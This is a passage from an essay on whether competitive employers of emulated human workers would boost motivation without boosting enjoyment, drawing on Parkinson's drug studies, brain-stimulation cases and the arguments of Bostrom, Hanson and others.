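Saved copies could also prevent compulsion from developing. The short-lived copies in Shulman's scenario would feel the immediate effect of an edit but not exist long enough to become sensitized, form new habits or go through withdrawal. The risk would return if the employer took its starting copy from a worker who had already spent months with the edit. The employer might well think that worker was the best one to copy, because they worked the longest hours. Every new copy would then start out already sensitized.

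## What happened when people's motivation systems were boosted

Drugs that raise dopamine signalling are probably the closest thing to a motivation edit that large numbers of people have had. Doctors have used them for decades to help people with Parkinson's disease move. The disease kills the midbrain neurons that produce dopamine, which leaves patients slow, stiff and often apathetic. The drugs make up for the loss, but they have given some patients new compulsions.

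Surviving neurons turn the standard drug, L-dopa, into dopamine and release it, so the brain keeps some control over the timing. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, switch on D2 and D3 receptors whether or not any neuron has released dopamine. D3 receptors are especially common in and around the nucleus accumbens, which wanting depends on. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) suggests that drugs acting mainly on D3 may cause more compulsions than those acting mainly on D2.

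Dopamine release fell in the rats that had learned to link sugar with illness. An agonist would keep stimulating the receptors despite such a fall, so it might remove the same signal to stop that an edit could, although the patient studies did not test this.

The disease itself probably does not cause the compulsions. According to Robinson and Berridge, unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions.

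### How often compulsions appear

Robinson and Berridge also write that up to 45% of patients on agonists may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, binge on food, shop or pursue sex. They cite *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018), whose figure is easy to misread.

Corvol's team interviewed 411 French patients every year for up to five years. At the start, 306 of them had no impulse control disorder, the medical term for compulsions of this kind. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought* reports that 94 of the 306 (31%) went on to develop one. Because patients stayed in the study for only 3.3 years on average, the team adjusted for this and estimated that 46.1% would develop a disorder within five years. The estimate was 51.5% for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4% for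 those who never had.

The figure "up to 45%" is about right as a five-year risk, but the share of patients who have a compulsion at any one time is lower. In Corvol's study, it rose from 19.7% at the start to 32.8% after five years.

Daniel Weintraub of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published the best-known survey in 2010. They randomly selected 3,090 patients at scheduled clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, sex, shopping and binge eating, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. A manufacturer supported the study. Penn Medicine reports that 17.1% of patients on dopamine agonists had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 6.9% of the other patients.

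Other studies counted different behaviors or identified them differently. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* (Barone, Antonini and colleagues, 2019) included punding, which is long, repetitive and apparently purposeless activity. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, also included compulsive hobbies and overuse of medication. For *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, Baig, Kelly and colleagues (2019) screened British patients with a questionnaire and then interviewed many of those who reported symptoms.

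| Study | What it counted | Period | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub's survey, from Penn Medicine | Four disorders | One visit | 17.1% on agonists, 6.9% not |
| Barone and colleagues | Four disorders and punding | One visit | 26.5 to 29.3% |
| Barone and colleagues | New cases of the same | Two years | 20.6% |
| Corvol | New impulse control disorders | Five years | 51.5% ever on agonists, 12.4% never |
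| Baig and colleagues | Symptoms on a questionnaire | One visit | 21 to 25% |
| *PRISM* | Any such behaviour, including hobbies | One survey | About 45% |

The PRISM figure is similar to Corvol's, but it covers a wider range of behaviour at a single point in time. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports a similar share in Brazil, where 42 of 90 patients had symptoms on a screening questionnaire.

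Baig and colleagues' interviews suggest how much a questionnaire can overstate the problem. Of the 88 patients they interviewed after a positive screening, 9 met the formal criteria for a disorder and another 29 had milder symptoms. If the other patients who screened positive were similar, only 2 or 3% of all the patients had a full disorder at that point. Among people without Parkinson's disease, 21% also screened positive, but the interviews confirmed a disorder in only two of them.

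These patients were in the early years of the disease and fewer of them took agonists than in Corvol's study, which probably explains part of the difference. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* found a clearer gap between patients and healthy people, with rates of 12.7% among 613 patients and 1.6% among 179 controls.

None of these studies assigned agonists at random, and younger patients are both more likely to receive them and more likely to develop compulsions. But in Corvol's study, compulsions were more common with higher doses and with longer treatment, and they gradually went away after patients stopped the drug, which makes it more likely that agonists cause them. L-dopa was less strongly linked to compulsions. If the same holds for emulations, an edit that increased dopamine release might cause fewer compulsions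 than one that kept dopamine receptors switched on.

The compulsions also come and go. In Barone and colleagues' study, about 9% of all patients developed one in a given year, and about 10% recovered from one. Some of Baig's patients said their circumstances directly affected how severe their symptoms were. One stopped overspending after joining several community groups, and another's overspending and hypersexuality eased as she recovered from a long period of low mood. An employer who edited lonely workers might therefore get worse results than one who edited workers with friends.

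Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010), in *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in Parkinson disease*, found that 5 of 26 patients who reduced or stopped a dopamine agonist developed anxiety, panic, low mood and craving for the drug. L-dopa did not relieve these symptoms, and all five patients had previously had compulsions. This resembles the withdrawal pattern the previous section set out for edited workers, so a firm should probably not expect to reverse such an edit quickly.

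### Wanting the medicine itself

Some patients come to crave their medication. In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, they take much more than their doctor prescribed, and a few visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Robinson and Berridge describe work in which the craving continued, and sometimes grew stronger, just after a dose, although earlier researchers had assumed that patients were trying to escape the misery of a dose wearing off.

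*Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission* (Evans, Pavese and colleagues, 2006) provides the most direct human evidence on wanting and liking. It compared eight patients who had this syndrome with eight who took their medication normally. Each patient had two brain scans with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that attaches to D2 receptors. The first scan was off medication and the second was after a dose of L-dopa. Dopamine competes with the tracer for the same receptors, so the drop in tracer binding between scans gave an estimate of how much dopamine the drug had released.

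L-dopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens, in patients with the syndrome. The amount released was related to punding and to how strongly patients said they wanted the drug, but not to how much they said they liked it.

Berridge's account predicts this result. But with only eight people, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to reach statistical significance, so Evans and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link with liking. They also couldn't tell whether the stronger dopamine response caused the overuse or resulted from it.

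Two studies of healthy volunteers give another reason for caution, because their results conflict. Each used the same tracer to measure how much dopamine amphetamine released in fewer than ten people. Drevets and colleagues found that dopamine release correlated with euphoria (*Amphetamine-induced dopamine release in human ventral striatum correlates with euphoria*, 2001). A year later, Marco Leyton and colleagues found that it was related to wanting more of the drug and not to a better mood. Studies this small can't settle which is right. The result from Parkinson's patients deserves some weight mainly because it agrees with the animal experiments, in which researchers changed dopamine directly.

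### Punding, hobbies and work

Punding is the effect of these drugs that looks most like compulsive work. The word is Swedish slang that amphetamine users in the 1960s and 1970s applied to their habit of taking things apart or sorting them for hours. Patients with Parkinson's disease do much the same, dismantling radios, lining up pebbles, or emptying and repacking a handbag, sometimes through the night.

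Clinicians have noticed that the activity often reflects a person's former job. An office worker may shuffle papers for hours, and a seamstress may collect and arrange buttons. This is one of the few signs that extra dopamine signalling can give people an urge to perform the actions of ordinary work. An emulated clerk might feel a similar urge to reorder files.

Patients give mixed accounts of whether they enjoy punding. In *Punding in Parkinson's disease* (2004), an earlier study by Evans's group, patients admitted that the activity was disruptive and unproductive, but they became irritable and unhappy when their families made them stop. Other patients have called it calming or absorbing. A strong urge could make someone upset at being interrupted even if they weren't enjoying themselves, but feeling calm is some evidence of enjoyment. So punding isn't a clear case of wanting without liking.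 It may bring mild pleasure, but less than the hours spent on it would suggest.

Estimates of how common punding is vary widely. The 2004 study found it in 17 of 123 patients (14%) and associated it with very high doses. Miyasaki and colleagues (2007) found it in only 4 of 291 (1.4%). *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* (2025) reports punding in 20.9% of 172 patients and compulsive hobbies in 18.0%. According to *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, researchers use different assessment methods and definitions, and it is hard to say when an activity such as sorting one's tools becomes excessive.

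Compulsive hobbies are more complex than punding and can produce something useful. Some patients begin to paint, write or build things for most of the day. In *Dopamine and the biology of creativity*, Lhommée and colleagues (2014) followed 11 patients who had become highly creative on their medication. After brain surgery for their movement problems, the patients needed much less medication, and only one was still creative a year later. For an employer, this is the most encouraging of the Parkinson's results, because the drugs seem to have produced sustained effort on skilled and varied tasks. It also suggests that the effort lasts only as long as the boost. The study doesn't show whether the patients had enjoyed painting more than other things.

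Compulsive paid work hardly appears in the figures. Standard questionnaires cover hobbies and projects, and about two-thirds of the patients Barone and colleagues followed for new cases were retired. Patients with jobs, and their doctors, might not think of longer working hours as a side effect.

Patients sometimes describe a compulsion as an old tendency that has grown stronger. Among Baig's patients with milder symptoms, 10 of the 17 binge eaters had tended to binge before they had Parkinson's disease, often under stress. By contrast, most patients with a full disorder described their behaviour as new or out of character. If edits worked the same way, a firm that chose people who already worked long hours might strengthen that tendency with a weak edit, but a strong edit could produce an interest that nobody had predicted.

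Very few studies include separate questions for patients about wanting and liking. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, describe a questionnaire by Berridge and others that does, with a version for patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome. One question is whether they get more enjoyment from their compulsion, such as gambling, or from eating a favourite food. At the time of the review, nobody had tested the questionnaire on a large scale.

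### Electrodes

Electrical stimulation is closer than any pill to what an editor could do to an emulation, because it acts on one place and starts immediately. The forum post *Are wireheads happy?* speculates about people with a wire in the brain's reward system who will do anything to keep it running. It argues that they might not be happy, and might only want the current to continue. A few real people have been in a similar position.

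In the 1960s and early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients at Tulane University in New Orleans. The most famous, whom Heath called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. The work is now notorious because Heath also hoped to change the man's homosexuality. One of B-19's electrodes was in the septal area, close to the nucleus accumbens. He could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button, and in one three-hour session he pressed it about 1,500 times. When the staff took the device away, he begged to press it a few more times.

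Heath took this as evidence of intense pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues later reread the reports and were less sure, noting that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying the stimulation felt wonderful. B-19 became sexually aroused and wanted to keep pressing, but the stimulation didn't lead to orgasm or seem to satisfy him. Berridge suggests that the electrode may have increased wanting, including the desire to press again, without producing much pleasure.

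This is plausible, but it relies heavily on what Heath left out. His reports list pleasure and warmth among B-19's feelings, and a missing quotation is weak evidence that a patient felt neither. *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963) is more informative because it records why two of Heath's earlier patients pressed their buttons. One said the septal button felt good, as though he were building up to an orgasm. He pressed it frantically because he could never get there, and this left him frustrated and nervous. The other patient's favourite button made him irritable. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

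The second man's experience may be the better model for skilled work. A programmer who always felt one step away from finding a bug might keep going for a very long time and find it unpleasant. But the stimulation may have worked by creating a false sense of being close to an answer, which he then pursued out of an ordinary wish to know, rather than by raising wanting through dopamine.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a similar case. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and found that stimulation also produced erotic feelings. She began stimulating herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. As in the previous case, she never reached orgasm, and she often felt anxious during stimulation. She felt some pleasure, but almost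 certainly not enough to explain what she gave up.

More recent work aims to help people with too little motivation. In a 2008 study, Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in three people with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. As soon as the stimulation began, one patient remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and he went the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. Neither noticed an immediate change in mood, so the interest in doing things seems to have come first.

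Schlaepfer's team then stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that connects the midbrain with the accumbens and other reward areas. All seven patients in *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depression* (2013) showed more interest in their surroundings during the operation, and six improved within days. In a later trial by Coenen and colleagues (2019), all 16 patients improved substantially at some point in the first year, and half were in remission at the end of it. But patients who received no current for the first two months also got better at first, perhaps because of the surgery itself, so it is unclear how much the stimulation added.

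Raising someone's motivation can do them a great deal of good. These patients had been unable to pursue things they might have enjoyed, and extra wanting could make that possible. A worker who already has plenty of drive has less to gain.

Stimulation of the accumbens can also produce real pleasure. Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012), in *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, describe a man receiving it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He grew happier as his doctors raised the voltage, until he felt ecstatic and told them it was too much. An electrode activates every fibre near its tip, including some that have nothing to do with dopamine. Moving it slightly or changing the current might therefore raise liking instead of wanting, which fits the small size of the hotspots in rats.

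Parvizi and colleagues (2013), in *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation of the Human Cingulate Gyrus*, tested two people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the anterior midcingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the brain involved in effort and control. Stimulation made their hearts beat faster, and both felt that a challenge was coming and that they had to get through it. One compared the feeling to driving towards a storm and having to push on over a hill. Pretending to switch on the current had no effect, and neither did stimulating sites a few millimetres away.

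An employer might find this determination more attractive than a craving because it can be applied to any task. But the feeling was not obviously pleasant. It included a sense of threat, although the first patient described the urge to push harder as more positive than negative. An emulated worker who felt like that all day could be productive and exhausted. Parvizi and colleagues stimulated only two patients, for seconds at a time, and did not test whether they would persist at a hard task.

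### When dopamine drugs change pleasure

In healthy volunteers, lowering dopamine has often reduced wanting without changing liking. Robinson and Berridge cite several such studies, including one by Brauer and de Wit (1997) in which a high dose of the dopamine blocker pimozide did not prevent the euphoria from amphetamine. If dopamine were the same thing as pleasure, blocking its receptors should have reduced that euphoria.

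Korb and colleagues (2020) came closest to repeating the rat experiments in people. They gave each of 131 volunteers amisulpride (which blocks dopamine receptors), naltrexone (which blocks opioid receptors) or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn sweet drinks or gentle strokes on the arm, while electrodes recorded small movements of their facial muscles. Both drugs made people work less hard for the drinks and frown more while they waited. Only naltrexone reduced positive facial reactions when people received the rewards they liked. This matches the animal findings well, but neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards, so the match depends on trusting effort and facial reactions more than self-reports.

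The strongest contrary evidence comes from music. Ferreri and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, tested 27 people in three sessions. Before each session, participants took a placebo, L-dopa or the dopamine blocker risperidone, without knowing which. They then rated their pleasure moment by moment while listening to songs, and bid their own money to keep some of them. Compared with the placebo, L-dopa raised both the pleasure ratings and the bids, and risperidone lowered both. Skin sweating, which increases with emotional arousal, changed in the same direction as the ratings.

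This weakens the case for the hazard, because solving a problem is probably more like listening to music than eating sugar. Neither problem-solving nor music satisfies a bodily need, and in both, the person spends most of the time expecting something and finding out whether it happens. If extra dopamine makes that process more enjoyable, an edited worker might like the job more, not just want to do it more.

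Two objections might help reconcile the result with Berridge's, but neither shows that listeners only wanted the music more. First, much of the pleasure of music may lie in anticipating what comes next, and dopamine could strengthen that anticipation without adding to the pleasure of the moment. But someone who enjoys anticipating a chorus is still enjoying something, so at most this means that extra dopamine adds pleasure only to the anticipation. Second, risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors and makes people drowsy, so its effects can't all count as evidence about dopamine, but L-dopa has neither problem.

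*Dopaminergic modulation of decision making and subjective well-being* (Rutledge et al., 2015) also found an effect on pleasure. Volunteers chose between certain and risky sums of money and regularly reported how happy they felt. L-dopa made them take more gambles when they stood to gain. It also increased the happiness they got from some winnings but not others, so it did not simply make them happier overall.

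L-dopa can also make people expect more pleasure, which would be less welcome in a worker. In *Dopamine enhances expectation of pleasure in humans*, Sharot and colleagues (2009) asked people to imagine holidays in various places, and gave them L-dopa while they imagined some of those places. The next day, people expected to be happier in the places they had imagined on the drug. Nobody went on the holidays, so the study can't show whether these expectations were too high. The older dopamine model described earlier predicts this kind of overestimate in a worker with steady extra dopamine.

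The human drug studies support a weaker claim than the rodent ones. Dopamine affects effort and pursuit more reliably than it affects pleasure, and for food and drugs the two effects are often independent. In the methamphetamine study described earlier, for example, effort and euphoria both rose, but largely independently of each other. For music and money, pleasure seems to rise somewhat too. Almost all of these studies used a single dose, so they can't show whether the extra enjoyment would last.

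### What carries over to an edited worker

Unlike patients with Parkinson's disease, an emulation of a healthy person would start with a normal dopamine system. The disease usually damages the dopamine supply to the dorsal striatum, which is important for movement, before it damages the supply to the nucleus accumbens. A dose of medication large enough to restore movement may therefore be too much for the accumbens. Some researchers think this mismatch explains the compulsions. An edit to an emulation could avoid this mismatch, but one that raised dopamine everywhere could still push the accumbens above its normal level.

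People who take agonists for other reasons help to separate the effects of the drugs from those of the disease. Doctors prescribe agonists for some benign tumours of the pituitary gland, usually to lower the hormone prolactin. Bilbao and colleagues combined 14 studies of such patients, with 1,323 participants. The odds of an impulse control disorder were 2.39 times higher for patients on agonists than for similar patients without them or for healthy people. The odds of punding were 2.53 times higher. There was no clear increase in gambling or shopping, but the studies were too small to rule one out.

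So the compulsions do not depend on having Parkinson's disease. How much the drugs raise the risk is less certain, because every study in the review had serious confounding and relied on patients' own reports. Most also assessed patients only once. Of the two that followed patients over time, one found no difference after 12 weeks. After a year, the other had found disorders in 8% of treated patients and in none of the untreated patients.

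In this review, patients on agonists did not score clearly higher on a general impulsiveness questionnaire. An edited worker might likewise seem as careful as ever in most of life but be compulsive about one or two things.

Differences in dosing are another reason the risk to emulations could be higher or lower than the risk to patients. A doctor chooses a dose to treat a tumour or a tremor and will normally lower it if the patient starts to gamble. An employer could keep strengthening an edit for as long as output rose. But the employer could also try many settings on copies of the same worker, and might find one that increased effort without causing compulsions. Even in Corvol's study, nearly half of the patients who took agonists were expected to go five years without a disorder.

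What people came to want matters as much as how many were affected. Most of the patients' urges were for food, sex, shopping or gambling, which would get in the way of a job. Punding takes up hours but produces little of value. An employer who boosted dopamine indiscriminately and then measured finished work might often conclude that the edit had failed. This counts against premise 3, that some edits will raise output by raising wanting alone. The patients with compulsive hobbies are the main exception. The patients in general also had kitchens, shops and casinos nearby, whereas an emulated worker might have nothing to pursue except the work.

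## Whether competition would preserve the enjoyment of work

If Shulman is right about competition, an employer's goodwill would not protect the enjoyment of work for long. Enjoyment would be safer if workers who like their jobs also do them better.

### Which moods would be most productive

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers whether a typical emulated worker would suffer or enjoy working hard. He warns against answering by imagining oneself in the worker's place. Surveys of living people don't help much either. Most people describe themselves as fairly happy or better, with a mean score of 3.1 out of a possible 4, but an emulation's mood need not depend on its circumstances in the same way. Its owner could adjust the mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Owners seeking the highest return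 would choose whichever mood made the emulation most productive in each job.

Moderate happiness seems to have served humans well, but Bostrom considers this a weak reason to expect that mood to be a fairly happy one, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help an edited worker in virtual reality. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and well regarded. If so, humans are more cheerful than their work requires, and the extra cheerfulness would last only while it remained a useful signal.

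Ten years earlier, Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had given reasons to doubt that signalling would preserve play and other enjoyable activities. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but emulations could reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect an emulation's abilities directly, without relying on displays. The paper described a possible future of "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which competition favours nonstop drudgery.

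In the later book, Bostrom suggests that joyful workers might waste energy or take creative leaps their employers don't want. He thinks the best attitude for most jobs might be a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes. At the extreme, he imagines someone running on a steep treadmill with no break until they die 49 years later.

In Bostrom's optimistic case, emulations could avoid miseries such as injury and illness, and could work in beautiful virtual surroundings at little cost. A commenter in the online reading group *Superintelligence 18* objected that workers who cared about luxury would lose out to workers who ignored it, though pleasant surroundings need not be distracting. Bostrom puts more weight on the possibility that the most productive state in most jobs is "joyful eagerness", which could make the emulation economy a kind of paradise. He does not say which case is more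 likely.

Berridge's research complicates the optimistic case, because joy and eagerness can vary separately. If output depends mostly on eagerness, an owner could raise eagerness and leave joy unchanged. The worker would then be keen to work but only mildly pleased by it. But if joy neither helps nor hurts output, adding it might cost an owner very little.

### Hanson's case for workaholic lives

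Hanson is much more hopeful. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that the first emulations would be copies of very productive people who are willing to work very hard. He has known many workaholics, often engineers, and judges their lives "usually no less than half as worth living" as average ones, and often far more. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. He thinks most would find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

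This defence concerns people whom firms select for their attitude to work, and it applies to edited workers only if the two groups are alike. Hanson mostly avoids the problem by assuming that editing would be limited. In an interview with Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he said that emulations would be hard to modify and that the few possible tweaks would have limited effects. But in *The Age of Em* he also expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware once about 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful mental tweaks exist. The hazard would arise if even one of those tweaks increased wanting without increasing liking.

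A copy of an engineer who loves the job starts with the engineer's wanting and liking, so the engineer's years of contentment are good evidence about how the copy will feel, at least at first. If a firm then raises the copy's wanting, that evidence becomes much weaker, because the engineer never lived with the new balance and might have hated it.

Selection has a related problem, because people work long hours for different reasons. *Workaholism, Work Engagement and Child Well-Being* describes workaholism as high effort with negative feelings, and work engagement as high effort with positive ones. *Live to Work or Love to Work* also separates engagement from "work craving", a form of addiction. But according to *Beyond the 9-to-5 grind*, some descriptions of workaholics include the fulfilment and excitement they get from hard work. Many of Hanson's engineers may simply be engaged, in which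 case we can learn little about compulsive workers from their happy lives.

A firm that selected people by output could easily end up with both people who enjoy their work and people who work compulsively without enjoying it. Cheng and Gu (2022), in *The Test Based on Meta-Analysis on “Does Workaholism Prefer Task Performance”*, combined 37 publications covering 57,352 people. People who worked more compulsively tended to perform better, especially in contextual performance, such as helping colleagues beyond one's formal duties. The strength of the link depended on which questionnaire researchers used, and a correlation can't show that compulsion improved anyone's work. Still, the finding gives little reason to think that a firm could identify compulsive workers by their poor results.

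The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks selection would go further than Hanson expects. Owners would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve. Such people might be happy enough, but Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't motivate workers with threats of pain. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, since employers today rarely use it. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. So workers could be highly productive without enjoying their work, even if no one edited their motivation.

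### Would stimulants be enough?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised the problem of editing more directly in *Book Review* (2016), his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book. He imagines employers running a simulated version of the stimulant Adderall on every worker all the time. Emulations have no bodies for the drug to damage, and an employer could apply it only to chosen parts of the brain and restore a backup if a worker became addicted or unwell. Alexander also worries about employers controlling the switch to a worker's reward centre. He does not distinguish wanting from liking, but an employer who cared only about effort might be satisfied with a switch that controlled only wanting.

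In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human minds have their present design because it works. Breaks help people get more done, however motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice a hidden problem, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who focus only on their immediate task. Hanson therefore doubts that "thoughtless workers" would be the most productive, at least early on, though he offers no assurances about the long term.

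This is a good argument against extreme focus, but it does not show that employers need to preserve pleasure. A worker could take regular breaks, daydream about the project and cultivate useful friendships, all because of a craving to finish it.

Experiments with stimulants give Hanson some support. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo before a series of knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and took more steps, but the total value of the items they chose fell. They still found the best solution roughly half the time. Their strategies became more random, and people who had been above average tended to end up below average.

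That last result should worry a firm that copies only the best workers. One possible reason for it, according to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, is that too much dopamine can make people impulsive and weaken their control over their own thinking. The results from Bowman and colleagues suggest that crude increases in drive may fail on difficult problems. But the team tested existing drugs, and an editor could try many changes that are more precise. A smaller or better-aimed edit might fix the problem without restoring enjoyment.

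### What liking is for

Enjoyment has a better chance of surviving if it does something useful that wanting cannot. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that enjoyment helps animals learn. Food matters to an animal mainly for its nutritional value, but the gut takes a long time to assess this. By then, the animal may have done many other things, and its brain has difficulty working out which of them produced the benefit. A pleasant taste provides an immediate estimate of the food's value, which the gut's later assessment can override.

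In ordinary reward learning, the learned value V changes in proportion to an error:

error = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward that arrives now. Dayan adds a quantity φ, which is a quick guess at how much a situation is worth in the long run:

error = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Liking corresponds to the part in square brackets, the change in the guess. A bite of something sweet raises φ, so the animal learns immediately that whatever led to the bite was worthwhile. Because φ enters only as a difference, it subtracts at one point whatever it adds at another, so it does not distort the final result of learning. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the real benefit later repays.

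Liking can make learning much faster. In a simple case of this model, suppose a programmer tries a new way of designing software. Each project has ten stages and pays 1 at the end, and each lesson moves a learned value 40% of the way to its target. Without liking, the first project raises only the value of the tenth stage, the second also raises the value of the ninth, and so on. The value of the first stage, where the programmer chose the design, doesn't reach half its correct level until the 24th project. If the programmer gets an accurate feeling of pleasure as soon as the design comes together, the first stage's value passes half its correct level on the second project.

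Inaccurate liking causes temporary mistakes. Dayan simulated an animal learning about three flavours. The animal was slow to value a flavour that was nutritious but not sweet, but eventually valued it most. The learned value of a very sweet flavour with no nutritional value rose quickly and then fell to zero. The animal learned the value of a moderately sweet and moderately nutritious flavour quickly and correctly. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested these predictions. In another simulation, liking faded before the nutritional benefit arrived, and the learned value rose quickly, dipped and then recovered. By analogy, a worker whose enjoyment ran out halfway through a long project might undervalue a good method for a time.

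Pleasure may also help with decisions. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent how good or bad things are for the creature having them, and he notes that theorists increasingly treat these feelings as a common currency for intuitive decisions. If those theorists are right, a worker with weak liking might struggle to choose between unlike things, such as polishing a report and helping a colleague. But Carruthers's theory also covers the pleasant and unpleasant side of desires, which is broader than liking in Berridge's sense.

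### Where weak liking would cost money

Dayan does not discuss employment, but the theory suggests that a worker with strong wanting and weak liking would be slow to learn which early choices lead to good results later. If so, an employer would lose most in jobs where results take a long time to arrive, nobody can fully spell out the right method in advance, and an experienced person can sense early on that something is going well. Scientific research, software design, teaching and management all fit this description to some extent. A researcher who felt nothing on noticing an odd result might work just as many hours but take years longer to learn which odd results are worth following up.

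Checking invoices is different because the software can flag an error within seconds, so early pleasure would add little to learning. The same may be true of answering routine customer questions or fixing small bugs covered by automatic tests.

Dayan also discusses a theory that extends liking beyond food to the pleasure of looking at pictures and other things. On that theory, the pleasure comes partly from the mind becoming better prepared for what it is likely to meet next. If solving a problem feels good for a similar reason, the enjoyment of research is closely tied to learning, and removing that enjoyment would be risky. Dayan is unsure how wanting would fit in here.

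An employer could avoid this disadvantage in several ways, however. Workers can reason about why a project failed, without waiting for the lesson to pass back through ten stages. A manager or an automatic score could supply early feedback. An editor of emulations might even write good guesses directly into the worker's learned values. Mathematically, starting with V equal to φ has exactly the same effect on learning as adding φ to the error. Dayan rejects this as an account of how animals learn about flavours, because it does not keep taste separate from learning, but an editor would not have to keep them separate.

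Copying weakens the protection further. Hanson expects firms to train one emulation and then copy it many times, so only the trainee needs to learn well. He also expects short-lived copies, like those in Shulman's scenario, to do most of the work. They cost a third to a half as much as workers who keep running, but what they learn on the job is mostly lost. A firm could let its trainees enjoy their work and edit the copies afterwards.

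More importantly, an edit that raises wanting need not weaken liking. A worker whose liking was intact would still have the early estimates that Dayan describes, so Dayan's theory gives employers a reason to leave ordinary liking alone but no reason to raise it along with wanting. High wanting could still make the estimates less useful if it led the worker to ignore them, as the high-dopamine mice seemed to ignore some of what they had learned about which lever took less work.

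Learning also depends more on the contrast between how good and bad steps feel than on how pleasant work is overall. A worker who felt dread after a bad decision and mild relief after a good one might learn as well as one who felt indifference and delight. The feelings that help a worker learn therefore need not be happy, which would fit the anxious worker in Bostrom's pessimistic case.

### Four ways to get more work

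An employer could raise wanting, liking or both, or could copy people who are already eager to work without altering their brains. Nobody has compared these options in emulations, so the effects below are inferences from research on animals, drug users and employees.

| Change | Likely effect on output | Likely effect on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Raise wanting only | Rises on familiar tasks with quick results, but may fall on hard problems | Finished work is about as pleasant as before, and the worker may miss out on better things |
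| Raise liking only | Uncertain, perhaps a modest rise | Rises |
| Raise both | Could rise the most, especially where workers must keep learning | Rises, though the worker may still overwork |
| Raise neither and select eager people | Rises, up to the level of the best people available | High if the people chosen love their work, lower if they are compulsive |

Raising liking alone would be the kindest edit, but it might disappoint an employer. It might add some drive, as in the hotspot experiments, or almost none, as in the mice given calorie-free sweeteners. Indiscriminate pleasure could also make the work worse. If every draft felt excellent, a writer would have little reason to revise, and Dayan's early estimates would no longer separate good drafts from bad ones.

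Raising both wanting and liking comes closest to joyful eagerness. Research on employees offers some evidence that this would improve performance. *Workload, Workaholism, and Job Performance* reports that engaged employees perform better than disengaged ones, and links their positive emotions to broader attention and to resources such as knowledge and social support. This research can't show how much of the benefit comes from enjoyment, since people may enjoy a job because they are good at it. An editor would also have to find the right strength for both changes. With ten possible strengths for each, that means testing 100 combinations, compared with ten for raising wanting alone.

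Selecting eager people is simpler than editing and avoids its risks. It also fits Hanson's picture best. But rival firms could hire copies of the same people, or of others nearly as good. Once they all did, selection would no longer give any firm an advantage, and editing would look more tempting.

An employer who measured only output might well raise wanting first and stop there. Suppose a firm tests edits on copies for one day and counts how many support tickets each copy closes. Ordinary copies close 100, copies with higher wanting close 115, and copies with both higher wanting and higher liking close 116. The extra ticket might be chance, and finding a reliable way to raise liking could take years. If liking helped copies learn, the benefit would take months to appear, so a one-day test would miss it. The count also wouldn't show whether a copy enjoyed closing tickets or only felt compelled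 to close them.

Competition would correct a firm's choice to boost wanting alone only if the missing enjoyment eventually made the work worse or more expensive. That might happen in research, where a rival whose scientists enjoyed their work could learn faster and win customers, so the first firm would have to copy its approach or lose business. In a firm that closes tickets, workers' enjoyment might give a rival no advantage. Whichever edit somebody found first would then spread, and it would probably be an edit to wanting alone.

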